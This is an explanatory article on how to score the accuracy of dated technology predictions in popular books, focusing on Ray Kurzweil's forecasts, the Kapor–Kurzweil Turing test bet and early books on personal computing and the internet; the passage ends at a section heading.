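# How accurate were technologists' predictions in popular books about coming technology?

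## What counts as an accurate prediction in a popular book?

Scientists, engineers and company founders have long written trade books, which are books for general readers, about what their technologies would soon do. Many gave dates for their predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur who had worked on text and speech recognition, predicted what the world would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Enough such dates have now passed for readers to compare the books with events. Readers have to make many decisions to do this, because few authors wrote their predictions to be scored.

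### Authors inside and outside the field

An insider is an author who, while writing the book, was founding or running an organization in its field or doing technical work there. Bill Gates was chairman and chief executive of Microsoft when *The Road Ahead* came out in 1995. Nicholas Negroponte, who published *Being Digital* the same year, directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Hans Moravec was a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University when he wrote *Mind Children* (1988). Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, wrote *Flesh and Machines* (2002) while directing MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. Francis Collins, who had led the US government's part of the Human Genome Project, was director of the National Institutes of Health when *The Language of Life* appeared in 2010.

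An outsider forecasts a field without doing technical or business work in it. Journalists, professional futurists and scientists from other fields are usually outsiders. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were outsiders to nearly all the technologies they listed in *The Year 2000* (1967), which they wrote at the Hudson Institute, a policy research group Kahn had co-founded. The theoretical physicist Michio Kaku was also an outsider when he wrote about computers and medicine in *Visions* (1997).

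An author can be an expert on one subject and a non-expert on another. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, counted Kurzweil as an expert on artificial intelligence (AI) because of his work in the computer industry. They gave his judgement no special standing on biology, although his law of accelerating returns was meant to cover the evolution of life as well as the growth of computing. The expert or non-expert label therefore applies to an author's forecasts on one subject, and a single book may need both labels.

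### Hit rate, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest measure of a book's accuracy is its hit rate, the share of scored forecasts that turn out true or mostly true, but this leaves out how sure the author was. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gave the example of a forecaster who is right half the time, a record that looks very different if they claimed 90% confidence than if they claimed 50%. Calibration measures how well stated confidence matches results. About 70% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. An author with a high hit rate can therefore still be overconfident, while a cautious author can be well calibrated even if few of their forecasts come true.

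The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone can score 0.25 by giving every event a 50% chance.

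Suppose a book contains ten flat statements that something "will" happen by a certain year, and four come true. The hit rate is 40% however the author felt about them. For a Brier score, someone has to supply a probability:

| Probability given to all ten | Squared gap for each of the 4 hits | Squared gap for each of the 6 misses | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.5425 |
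| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

An author who gives all ten statements the same probability cannot do better than 0.24. The score in the top row is 0.3025 higher, which is the square of the gap between 95% and 40%, and all of that excess comes from overconfidence. Getting below 0.24 takes some ability to tell likely statements from unlikely ones. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls this resolution and lists it with calibration among the components of the score. An author who had said 80% for the four hits and 20% for the six misses would have scored 0.04.

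### Confidence in a book without numbers

Trade books rarely give probabilities, so the 95% in that table is a guess about what "will" means. With a guess of 80%, the score for the same predictions falls from 0.5425 to 0.40. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, called it inappropriate to put a Brier score on forecasts of this kind, and for most books that is right. A Brier score can illustrate the penalty for overconfidence, but a scorer can only infer the author's calibration from indirect evidence.

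A prediction's wording is one source of evidence about how confident the forecaster was, and *The Year 2000* is a rare case in which the wording comes close to a number. Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. They explained that some responsible expert could be found who thought each one a strong prospect, and that they themselves probably agreed in "about 90-95 per cent" of cases. A panel later judged about 45% of the list accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered a weaker reading, in which Kahn and Wiener meant only that each item had a great likelihood of, say, 65% to 90%. He rejected it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%.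 If those 25 were less likely than the first hundred, each of the hundred had to be above 83%. Assigning 90% to each of the hundred forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.45 (lower is better), while assigning 45% to each would have given just under 0.25.

The inference is good, though it needed two lists and an unusual remark about betting odds. Most books offer a scorer much less.

A forecast's timing error is the gap between the date given in the book and the date the event happened. If an author's dates are unbiased, some events should happen earlier than predicted and others later. If nearly all happen later, the author tended to predict events too early, whatever the tone of the prose. When a predicted event is overdue, only its minimum timing error is known. Leaving out overdue forecasts makes an author who predicted events too early look more accurate than he or she was.

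Authors' assessments of their own predictions are evidence about their habits and should not enter the score. People misremember their past predictions in their own favour, and they also reinterpret them. Kurzweil's self-assessment was far more generous than the one by Armstrong and colleagues, who took this as a sign that he made poor use of feedback. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, wrote in 1965 that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and later maintained that he had never called the achievements of AI impossible. Armstrong and colleagues held him to the 1965 text, and the score for any popular book should likewise depend only on its wording.

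### Which statements to count

A concrete forecast is a statement about the future that has a checkable outcome and a date or period, given or clearly implied. Much of what looks like prediction in a trade book fails this test. Armstrong and colleagues sorted predictions about AI into four types, and their sorting works for other technologies:

- Timelines and outcomes give dates for particular milestones.
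- Scenarios are conditional: if someone builds a cheap, easily copied machine with human abilities, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans are claims that a given method will work if someone tries it.
- Issues and metastatements are claims about the field as a whole, such as that a certain approach cannot succeed.

A hit rate can include all timelines and outcomes, but it should include a scenario only if its condition came about, and a plan only if somebody carried it out. Some scenarios should be left out altogether, such as the "surprise-free projections" that make up much of Kahn and Wiener's book. They warned that such a projection might have a chance of less than one in a hundred and still be likelier than any single alternative, so marking it wrong would penalize Kahn and Wiener for a claim they never made. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*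 (2010) holds that a technology forecast can succeed without being accurate. That may well be so for a planning exercise, but readers still need to know how accurate past predictions were to decide how far to believe the next book.

Vague terms rule out many more statements. Muehlhauser examined a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 doesn't have this problem. Researchers have to interpret nearly every forecast to some degree, and *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) includes the amount of interpretation among its measurements.

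How predictions are selected matters as much as how they are worded. Most arguments about long-range forecasting, as Muehlhauser complained, consist of anecdotes: optimists list old forecasts that now look prescient, and pessimists list blunders. Both lists can be accurate, but neither gives a hit rate, because nobody knows how many other statements the compiler passed over. A hit rate requires choosing a chapter or passage before looking at outcomes, then including every dated or measurable statement in it. A measurable claim with no date in or around it should be listed too, but left out of the hit rate, because without a deadline it can come true but never fail.

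Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 forecasts. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky tried to avoid a biased sample by looking for people who were not famous for having been right, and settled on three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research firm Arb then gathered about a third of their non-fiction and pulled out every prediction it could find. Most had no date, so Arb usually filled in the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. This gives a larger sample, but it means the scorer partly invents those deadlines.

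Sampling a book's statements doesn't show what its author left out, so missing the web entirely doesn't lower a book's hit rate. Readers have to weigh such omissions separately.

### Three kinds of forecast

A forecast about an invention can concern what it will be able to do, how widely people will use it, or how it will affect society. "A car will drive across the country with nobody touching the wheel" is a capability forecast, "One new car in ten will drive itself" is an adoption forecast, and "Road deaths will halve because of self-driving cars" is a social-effect forecast. Arb similarly separated predictions purely about technology from those about its interaction with the economy or culture.

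Predictions about a technology are best scored separately from predictions about its effects. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from that period with what followed, and found those about the effects of technology significantly less accurate than those about technological change itself. Muehlhauser described a similar impression from his reading in *Futurism's Track Record*: futurists did fairly well at predicting what would be feasible, but tended to expect it too soon and showed little ability to foresee which products would sell or how they would affect society in the long run. In a combined score, an author who writes mostly about chips will therefore tend to beat one who writes mostly about schools, even if the two are equally skilled.

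### From sentence to score

A scorer next has to decide where one forecast ends and another begins. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer who scored the book marked the first claim false and the second true. That gives one hit out of two, but scoring the claims as a single forecast would give a miss or, at best, a partial hit. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, some readers defended the split, arguing that "though" joins two independent assertions. Others replied that the remark about local roads only clarified the first claim and added next to nothing. A workable rule is to split a sentence wherever one part could come true without the other, and to note that the parts belong together.

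Predictions that use "may", "might" or "could" should be counted separately. In a table of human readings of probability words in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), "very likely" is about 85%, "quite likely" 72% and "may" just under 50%, though the last figure is based on a small count. "Possible" is even less clear. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a synthesis of 20 studies by Mosteller and Youtz found broad agreement on most of 52 expressions, with "possible" the notable exception. An author who writes that something may happen by 2010 deserves little credit if it does and is hardly refuted if it doesn't. Counting such statements with firmer predictions would reward hedging under lenient scoring, while strict scoring would treat the author as more confident than the sentence was.

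Words like "many" and "routinely" need different treatment because they make the predicted outcome vague without changing the stated confidence. In the instructions published in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong told his volunteers to decide what a reader in 1999 would have taken such words to mean. He also told them to consider whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have used it to get ahead of someone who did not. He gave ambiguous predictions no benefit of the doubt. A prophecy that two mighty towers will fall, for example, seems to point to one event after September 2001, but a reader beforehand could have applied it to almost anything.

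How late a forecast can come true and still count as accurate is partly a judgment call. Armstrong allowed two years, so a forecast for 2009 counted if it was true by 2011, because Kurzweil had squeezed many of his expectations into a round ten years. Some readers wanted a longer allowance. One argued that a forecast about solar power should not count as wrong for coming true two or three years late. Scorers can avoid much of this dispute by setting the allowance beforehand, marking anything later as a miss, and recording the timing error alongside it. This method distinguishes a book whose forecasts mostly came true four years late from one whose forecasts never came true.

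Each prediction is rated on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false, or false. The first two count as hits. The treatment of undecided cases can change the hit rate considerably. Among Asimov's predictions purely about technology, Arb marked 11 correct, 4 incorrect, and 8 ambiguous or near misses. Karnofsky left out the last group and reported a hit rate of 73%; including those eight in the denominator lowers it to 48%. Undecided cases belong in the denominator because a prediction that nobody can settle was of little use to the reader.

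### Easy forecasts and linked forecasts

Armstrong told his volunteers not to mark a statement down for being trivial, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as true. This keeps hindsight from affecting the verdict, since much that seems obvious now was open to doubt then. But it also lets an author raise a hit rate by predicting the obvious, so Arb graded difficulty separately, from 1 for things already generally known to 5 for predictions with no trend to go on. Heinlein's overall hit rate was 32%, leaving out ambiguous cases, but on predictions graded 4 or 5 he had one success and sixteen failures. Asimov did about as well on the hard predictions as on the rest.

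The grades are still guesses made in hindsight. It would be better to compare the predictions with what an ordinary informed person would have predicted at the time, or with an extrapolation of the existing trend, but Muehlhauser found that such baselines are seldom available. The 50% expected from a coin toss is not a good substitute, because most specific claims that anyone could invent about the future are false. A hit rate of 40% on specific, surprising claims is therefore well above chance.

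Linked forecasts also distort the count. If chips keep improving at the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, forecasts about laptops, supercomputers and processing costs will tend to come true together. Twenty such forecasts carry far less information than twenty unrelated ones. Authors and scorers may also count them differently. If three forecasts depend on a fourth, an author who claims four hits when they all come true may admit only one mistake when the fourth fails, while a scorer counts four. Grouping linked forecasts, and reporting the number of groups along with the number of forecasts, keeps one lucky or unlucky assumption from deciding a book's score.

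### Who judges

Authors are poor judges of their own predictions, and their admirers and critics are hardly better. Armstrong and colleagues recommended hiding the author's name where possible, because a reputation in one field affects how people judge claims about another. This is rarely practical with a famous book. Armstrong's panel for Kurzweil had nine volunteers, who each received the 172 statements in a different random order so that nobody could pick out favourites. The panel for *The Year 2000* had eight experts from a range of scientific fields. Their scale ran from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, down to "What?", so it mixed how true a forecast was with how impressive it was. The experts differed greatly in how many of the hundred innovations they thought had happened, and they agreed most where the wording was plain, as with direct satellite broadcasts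 to homes.

Language models can now do some of this work. Spicer used one to extract and score the forecasts in a newspaper article by Asimov, then compared the results with Arb's. Seven of the ten forecasts that appeared in both sets received the same score. The sets also differed in which forecasts they included, probably in part because the model treated as one forecast what Arb's readers had split into several.

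Human panels can score the same book differently. Nine volunteers given random lists of Kurzweil's statements judged 42% of them true or weakly true, while a second group, who chose which statements to judge, found 30%. Since these panels differed by 12 points on one book, a gap of a few points between two authors scored by different panels is no evidence that either was the better forecaster.

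## How well did Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions do?

Readers have scored Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions more thoroughly than those of any other author of popular books on technology. The scores range from 7% correct to 94%, which was Kurzweil's own first count. Most of this spread comes from differences in how scorers chose, divided and interpreted his sentences, but no outside panel gave him a score above 50%.

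### Extending a curve

Kurzweil began collecting data on technology around 1980 so that he could design his products for the world as it would be when he finished them. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) wrote that he had realized most inventions fail because of bad timing, even when the gadget works.

Kurzweil started with a measure of price or capacity, such as the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and he extended that line to a future year. He then asked what people could do with that much computing at that price. He called the underlying pattern the law of accelerating returns. Any one technology, such as the vacuum tube, follows an S-shaped curve and eventually stops improving. By then engineers have good reason to develop a successor, so the overall growth continues. The integrated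 circuits of Moore's law were, by his count, the fifth technology in a series that began with the machines used in the 1890 US census.

Kurzweil built three books on this idea, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) in the 1980s. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which Armstrong's volunteers scored, supports its dated predictions with a century of computing data. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he treated the law mathematically and applied it far more widely, following the trend until intelligence spreads out from Earth and saturates the universe. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes this broader law as Moore's law used as a template for technology in general.

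The curve supports only some of the predictions. Kurzweil excluded technologies that do not process information, and he accepted that the law cannot be used to predict which company or technical standard will win. He applied the law to medicine by arguing that the genome is a kind of software. But many of his predictions for 2009 and 2019 were about what people would wear, how teachers would spend the day and how long everyone would live. He had to rely on judgement for these because a chart of computing prices cannot show when such changes will happen.

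### Kurzweil's own scores

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 for that year and that it was wrong to single out seven. He counted 89 as entirely correct, 13 as "essentially correct", 3 as partially correct, 2 as about ten years off and 1 as wrong, according to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). By Kurzweil's count, 102 of the 108, or 94%, were entirely or essentially correct.

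By October Kurzweil was counting 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, the 86% that his admirers still quote. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, arguing that the book gave decades, not exact years. This rule is not unreasonable, since Armstrong also allowed two years' grace. Without it, Kurzweil's score falls only to 78%, so lateness explains little of the gap between his assessment and everyone else's.

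Kurzweil repeated the 86% figure in an interview with Fortune (2017). Asked for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009, but said it was "not completely wrong" because experimental ones had existed. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him, still used the figure in 2026 in the title of Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*.

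### Outside scores

Armstrong began his 2013 study, *Assessing Kurzweil*, by rating ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one that he could not classify. He then asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and on Reddit's futurology page. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them submitted ratings. Of their verdicts, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. The second volunteer group was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong still concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster.

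In the 2013 data, one volunteer assessed all 172 statements, but most assessed far fewer. The programmer and essayist Dan Luu later counted 506 assessments, or about three per statement. With so few, a couple of strict or lenient volunteers can move the total by several points.

In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with many more helpers, using 105 statements Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Thirty-four people made 3,078 assessments, and 24 of them judged every statement. About 24% of the verdicts were true or weakly true, and about 65% were false or weakly false. Half of all verdicts were outright "false".

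Luu objected that pooled verdicts do not show how many predictions came true, and looked instead at the average score for each statement. Only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false". Averaging is also biased, because a statement reaches either end of the scale only if its scores are nearly unanimous. Both methods show far more outright failures than outright successes.

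Luu's figure of 7% comes from a different list. Diamandis had cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions to support the 86% figure, so Luu rated the items on that list as it then stood. Luu judged each item strictly as written, and an item with several parts failed if any part did. Of the 59 items rated, 4 had come true. Counting the arguable cases as correct gives 7 of 62, or 11%. The items are dated from 1985 to 2019 and are mostly summaries by Wikipedia's editors. The list omits some of Kurzweil's best and worst forecasts, including those on chess and life expectancy. The 7% is therefore a fair answer to Diamandis, but a poor estimate of how well a reader would have done by relying on the 1999 book.

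| Scorer | Target years | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 assessors, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

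### One sentence, several verdicts

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He later scored this as true. People carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped iPods to their blouses, and manufacturers were building computers into hearing aids. Rennie accepted all of these as computers, and even as jewellery. But Kurzweil also wrote that rings and pins would have high-resolution displays, and that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Hardly anyone did. In Wikipedia's version of the prediction, people use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked that false because only the book-sized ones were in use. Scorers can find a hit or two if they judge each clause separately, but not if they require the whole passage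 to be right.

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" in 2009, and whether he was right depends on what "commonly" means. In January 2010 he maintained that many if not most semiconductors were already three-dimensional. In the longer document he narrowed this to most of the chips made for image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices. Rennie called three-dimensional chips a niche product. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey with a forecast that they would make up about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and about 6% of the rest. Kurzweil defended himself with a similar forecast, that chips stacked by one leading method would have 6% of the semiconductor market in 2015. A projected 6% share six years after the deadline is hard to reconcile with common use in 2009.

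Kurzweil similarly defended his prediction that people speaking different languages would commonly use translation by telephone. He pointed to smartphone apps that had come out towards the end of 2009, though he allowed that one could quibble over how common they were. The October document treats the forecast as a claim about the "existence" of the technology. He argued that he had predicted only that displays that project images into the eye would exist, not that they would be common. He therefore accepted the availability of a product for sale as sufficient evidence for predictions both with and without the word "commonly".

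One reader in the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil calls something "common" if it is on sale, whatever its price and however few people buy it. Another thought the volunteers might not have known about the newest devices. Both explanations may be partly right, but neither justifies the 86%, because someone who bought the book in 1999 would have taken "common" in its ordinary sense and planned accordingly.

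A generous reading can also reduce a prediction to something that was already true when it was made. Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would wear them in their clothes. Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum that if phones and tablets count, computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil spoke, because the BlackBerry and the Treo had been on sale since 2002.

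### The clearest hits and misses

Computer chess was Kurzweil's clearest success. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* he predicted that a machine would defeat the world champion by 1998, or by 2000 according to Luu. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess suited Kurzweil's method unusually well because Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, so playing strength closely tracked computing speed.

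In the same book he predicted that early in the 21st century, portable computers with wireless links would serve as gateways to international networks of libraries and databases. About 2 million people had internet access in 1990, and about 124 million had it in 2000. Rennie thought that Kurzweil's admirers gave him too much credit for originality. By 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals of Minitel, a state-backed online service, to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, and about 40 online services had 750,000 customers in the United States. Rennie's criticism is fair about the idea, but Kurzweil deserves some credit for correctly forecasting its spread, which others had doubted. In 1987 an American newspaper report called the vision of an electronic society "illusory".

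Of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the 34 assessors rated two about society as the most accurate. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), they gave an average of 1.3 to his prediction that a human underclass would still exist. They gave an average of 1.4 to his prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, and that privacy would still be a major political issue because databases would record almost every move a person made. The underclass prediction is close to a forecast of no change. The privacy prediction is more impressive because it combines a technology, a way of using it and a political result, and all three turned out roughly as he described.

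The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and marked all five false. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through special glasses. He also predicted that an artificial sense of touch would be widely available and fully convincing, and that many people would prefer meeting in virtual reality even when the other person was nearby. Most of the other predictions depended on convincing artificial touch, which did not arrive, so the five failures amount to one or two separate mistakes.

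Kurzweil made a larger mistake about life expectancy, which he predicted in 1999 would be "over one hundred" by 2019. The blog Future and Cosmos (2019) compared that with the latest US figure of 78.9 years, which had been falling. In a 2001 essay he went further, predicting that within ten years medicine would add more than a year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passed. He claimed that the gain was already almost half a year annually. Luu found that it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up.

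Kurzweil has since moved the date for this turning point. In 2016 he expected it by 2029. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reported that he thought ageing could stop being a one-way street within about a decade. If that describes the same event, then over 25 years the predicted date has slipped by about 25 years, from 2011 to about 2036.

### Was he right but a decade early?

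Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate when he looked further ahead. The share of verdicts that were true or weakly true fell from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019. Some of the drop may come from the change of panel, since the second group's share in 2013 was only six points above the 2019 figure. But half of the 2020 verdicts were outright "false", a larger share than the nine volunteers' false and weakly false verdicts combined.

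Kurzweil's defenders suggest that he gets the facts right but the dates wrong, so that the real 2019 looked like his 2009. If he was ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should come true around 2029. Another version is that progress runs at half the speed he expected, which would move them to around 2039. One reader of the 2020 results gave the ten-year version a 15% chance and the half-speed version 25%, leaving 60% for neither.

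Individual predictions fit neither version well. The best evidence for the defence is that translation apps and live captions became useful in the late 2010s, about ten years behind schedule. But the chess victory came a year early. Kurzweil expected the cables between computers and their accessories to be disappearing by 2009, and Luu found them nowhere near gone in 2022. The 1999 book predicted that carbon nanotube chips would be the prevailing type by 2019, but a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that there was still no sign of them coming. The predicted turning point in ageing has moved about a year later with each year that has passed. No single correction to his dates would have fixed these errors, since some events came early, others came years late, and others still have not happened.

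Scoring the old predictions again at a later date would also overstate his accuracy. Most of them stay true once they come true, so the score on almost any list of future inventions will rise if the scorer waits. It can even rise by accident. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to take place at a distance by 2019. Both predictions were false that year and became true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

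Kurzweil took up forecasting and drew his curves to get the timing right, so a ten-year delay is a significant error. An entrepreneur who believed him in 1999 and prepared a translation service for 2009 would probably have run out of money before the technology was good enough.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is not due yet. In 1999 he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, thought Kurzweil was postponing that date, but Kurzweil confirmed it in a June 2024 email that Marcus (2024) published. Kurzweil defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, and wrote that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction. He added that matching the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer. Marcus stood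 by his own forecast that AGI will not arrive by 2029.

On a podcast in January 2026, Kurzweil described AGI as having expertise in thousands of fields and being able to combine insights from all of them, which no educated human can do. A system could meet the 2024 definition and still fall well short of this one, so anyone scoring the prediction should choose a definition before 2029.

Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that he got the date by working out how much computing a human mind needs, about a trillion calculations per second, and reading the year off his chart of computing prices. But in the 1999 book he put the brain's capacity at 20 quadrillion calculations per second, 20,000 times as much. By the figures he gave in the interview, a dollar bought 75 quadrillion times more computing after 81 years, so the amount doubled about every 17 months. At that pace, a 20,000-fold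 increase takes around 20 years. The date therefore depends at least as much on a threshold that nobody could measure as on the chart's impressively straight line.

Most experts thought he was far too early. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his statements, he recalls that Stanford University held a conference on the prediction in 2000, attended by several hundred AI specialists. He says about 80% agreed that machines would reach human level but expected it to take a hundred years. That figure comes from his memory of a show of opinion, not from a survey with published questions. It does fit the response he met elsewhere from neuroscientists and AI researchers, who objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do it.

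In 2002 he put money on the forecast. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In Alan Turing's test, from 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with people and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing left out many details, including how long the conversation should last. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out rules to fill the gaps:

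- Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial.
- At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.
- Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins.

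The ranking makes this test demanding because one of the four candidates has to come last, so even a program that nobody could tell from a person might fail by bad luck. Each session includes at least three trials, and the rules do not specify how to combine the results. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, has to settle such details.

Several programs have passed easier versions of the Turing test. Kurzweil rejected the first widely reported pass, by a chatbot called Eugene Goostman in 2014, and posted a transcript to show its weaknesses. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked for five minutes to a person and a program at the same time. They picked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 as the human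 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in Finland completed 36 games against a language model, with 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided. The judges did no better than guessing, and the result met the standard for a pass that the researchers had set in advance.

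None of this settles the bet. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that such brief conversations cannot expose weaknesses in long-term coherence or abstract reasoning. Kapor's judges would have two hours with each candidate, while participants in the 2025 experiment had five minutes. The paper also treats a score well above 50% as a warning sign, because judges should choose a perfect imitation of a person only half the time. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes a dispute among people who think language models have passed the test and are intelligent, people who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and people who think they have not passed. AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge University.

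Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win the bet. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put it to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and by October 2025 the 525 participants gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass. On a separate question about a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges, the median date was May 2029, less than eight months before Kurzweil's deadline. A pass would confirm his date more than his reasoning. He argued that reverse-engineering the human brain would produce programs able to think like people, whereas today's language models got their abilities from training on huge amounts of text.

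The broader forecast of AGI is harder to judge because people disagree about whether it has come true. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It assesses the model against tests that researchers have proposed, including ARC-AGI-3, in which a program must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning between steps.

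Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people picked for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, gave a much later median date for AGI in spring 2026: 2050. The panel's definition required a system to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That requires more skill than Kurzweil's educated human has, though on fewer tasks, and the panel answered before Astra came out.

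Kurzweil has kept his predicted date for human-level AI. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reports that in September he still expected it around 2029. In a 2026 interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said that people would not be convinced in 2026, but perhaps would be in 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, the forecast has three years to run, and it looks far stronger than it did to the experts at Stanford.

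## How well did books foresee personal computing and the internet?

Kurzweil's best predictions were about things that depended mostly on computing speed. Authors who wrote about personal computers and the internet also had to predict what people would buy and how they would live, which proved much harder.

Christopher Evans, Nicholas Negroponte, Bill Gates and Michael Dertouzos all wrote about computing as insiders. Evans, a psychologist, wrote *The Mighty Micro* (1979) when personal computers were still new. He worked in the computer science division of Britain's National Physical Laboratory from 1964 until his death in 1979, according to *Christopher Evans (computer scientist)*. Negroponte's *Being Digital* was published in February 1995 and Gates's *The Road Ahead* that November. Gates wrote his book with Nathan Myhrvold, a senior technologist at Microsoft, and the journalist Peter Rinearson.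 Dertouzos, who wrote *What Will Be* (1997), had directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science since 1974, according to a speaker's biography from IW3C2, which runs the World Wide Web conferences.

Clifford Stoll is harder to classify, because he understood networks well but did not build them for a living. He was an astronomer in Berkeley who had caught a hacker linked to the KGB, and he had been online for years before he attacked the internet in *Silicon Snake Oil*, published in March 1995.

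Elon University keeps a database that makes it easier to check what such books predicted. *Internet Predictions Database* (2005) describes a collection of more than 4,000 statements that hundreds of technology specialists made between about 1990 and 1995. Many entries quote the passage and give its page number, so anyone scoring the predictions does not have to rely on the famous ones.

### Gates's twenty-year deadline

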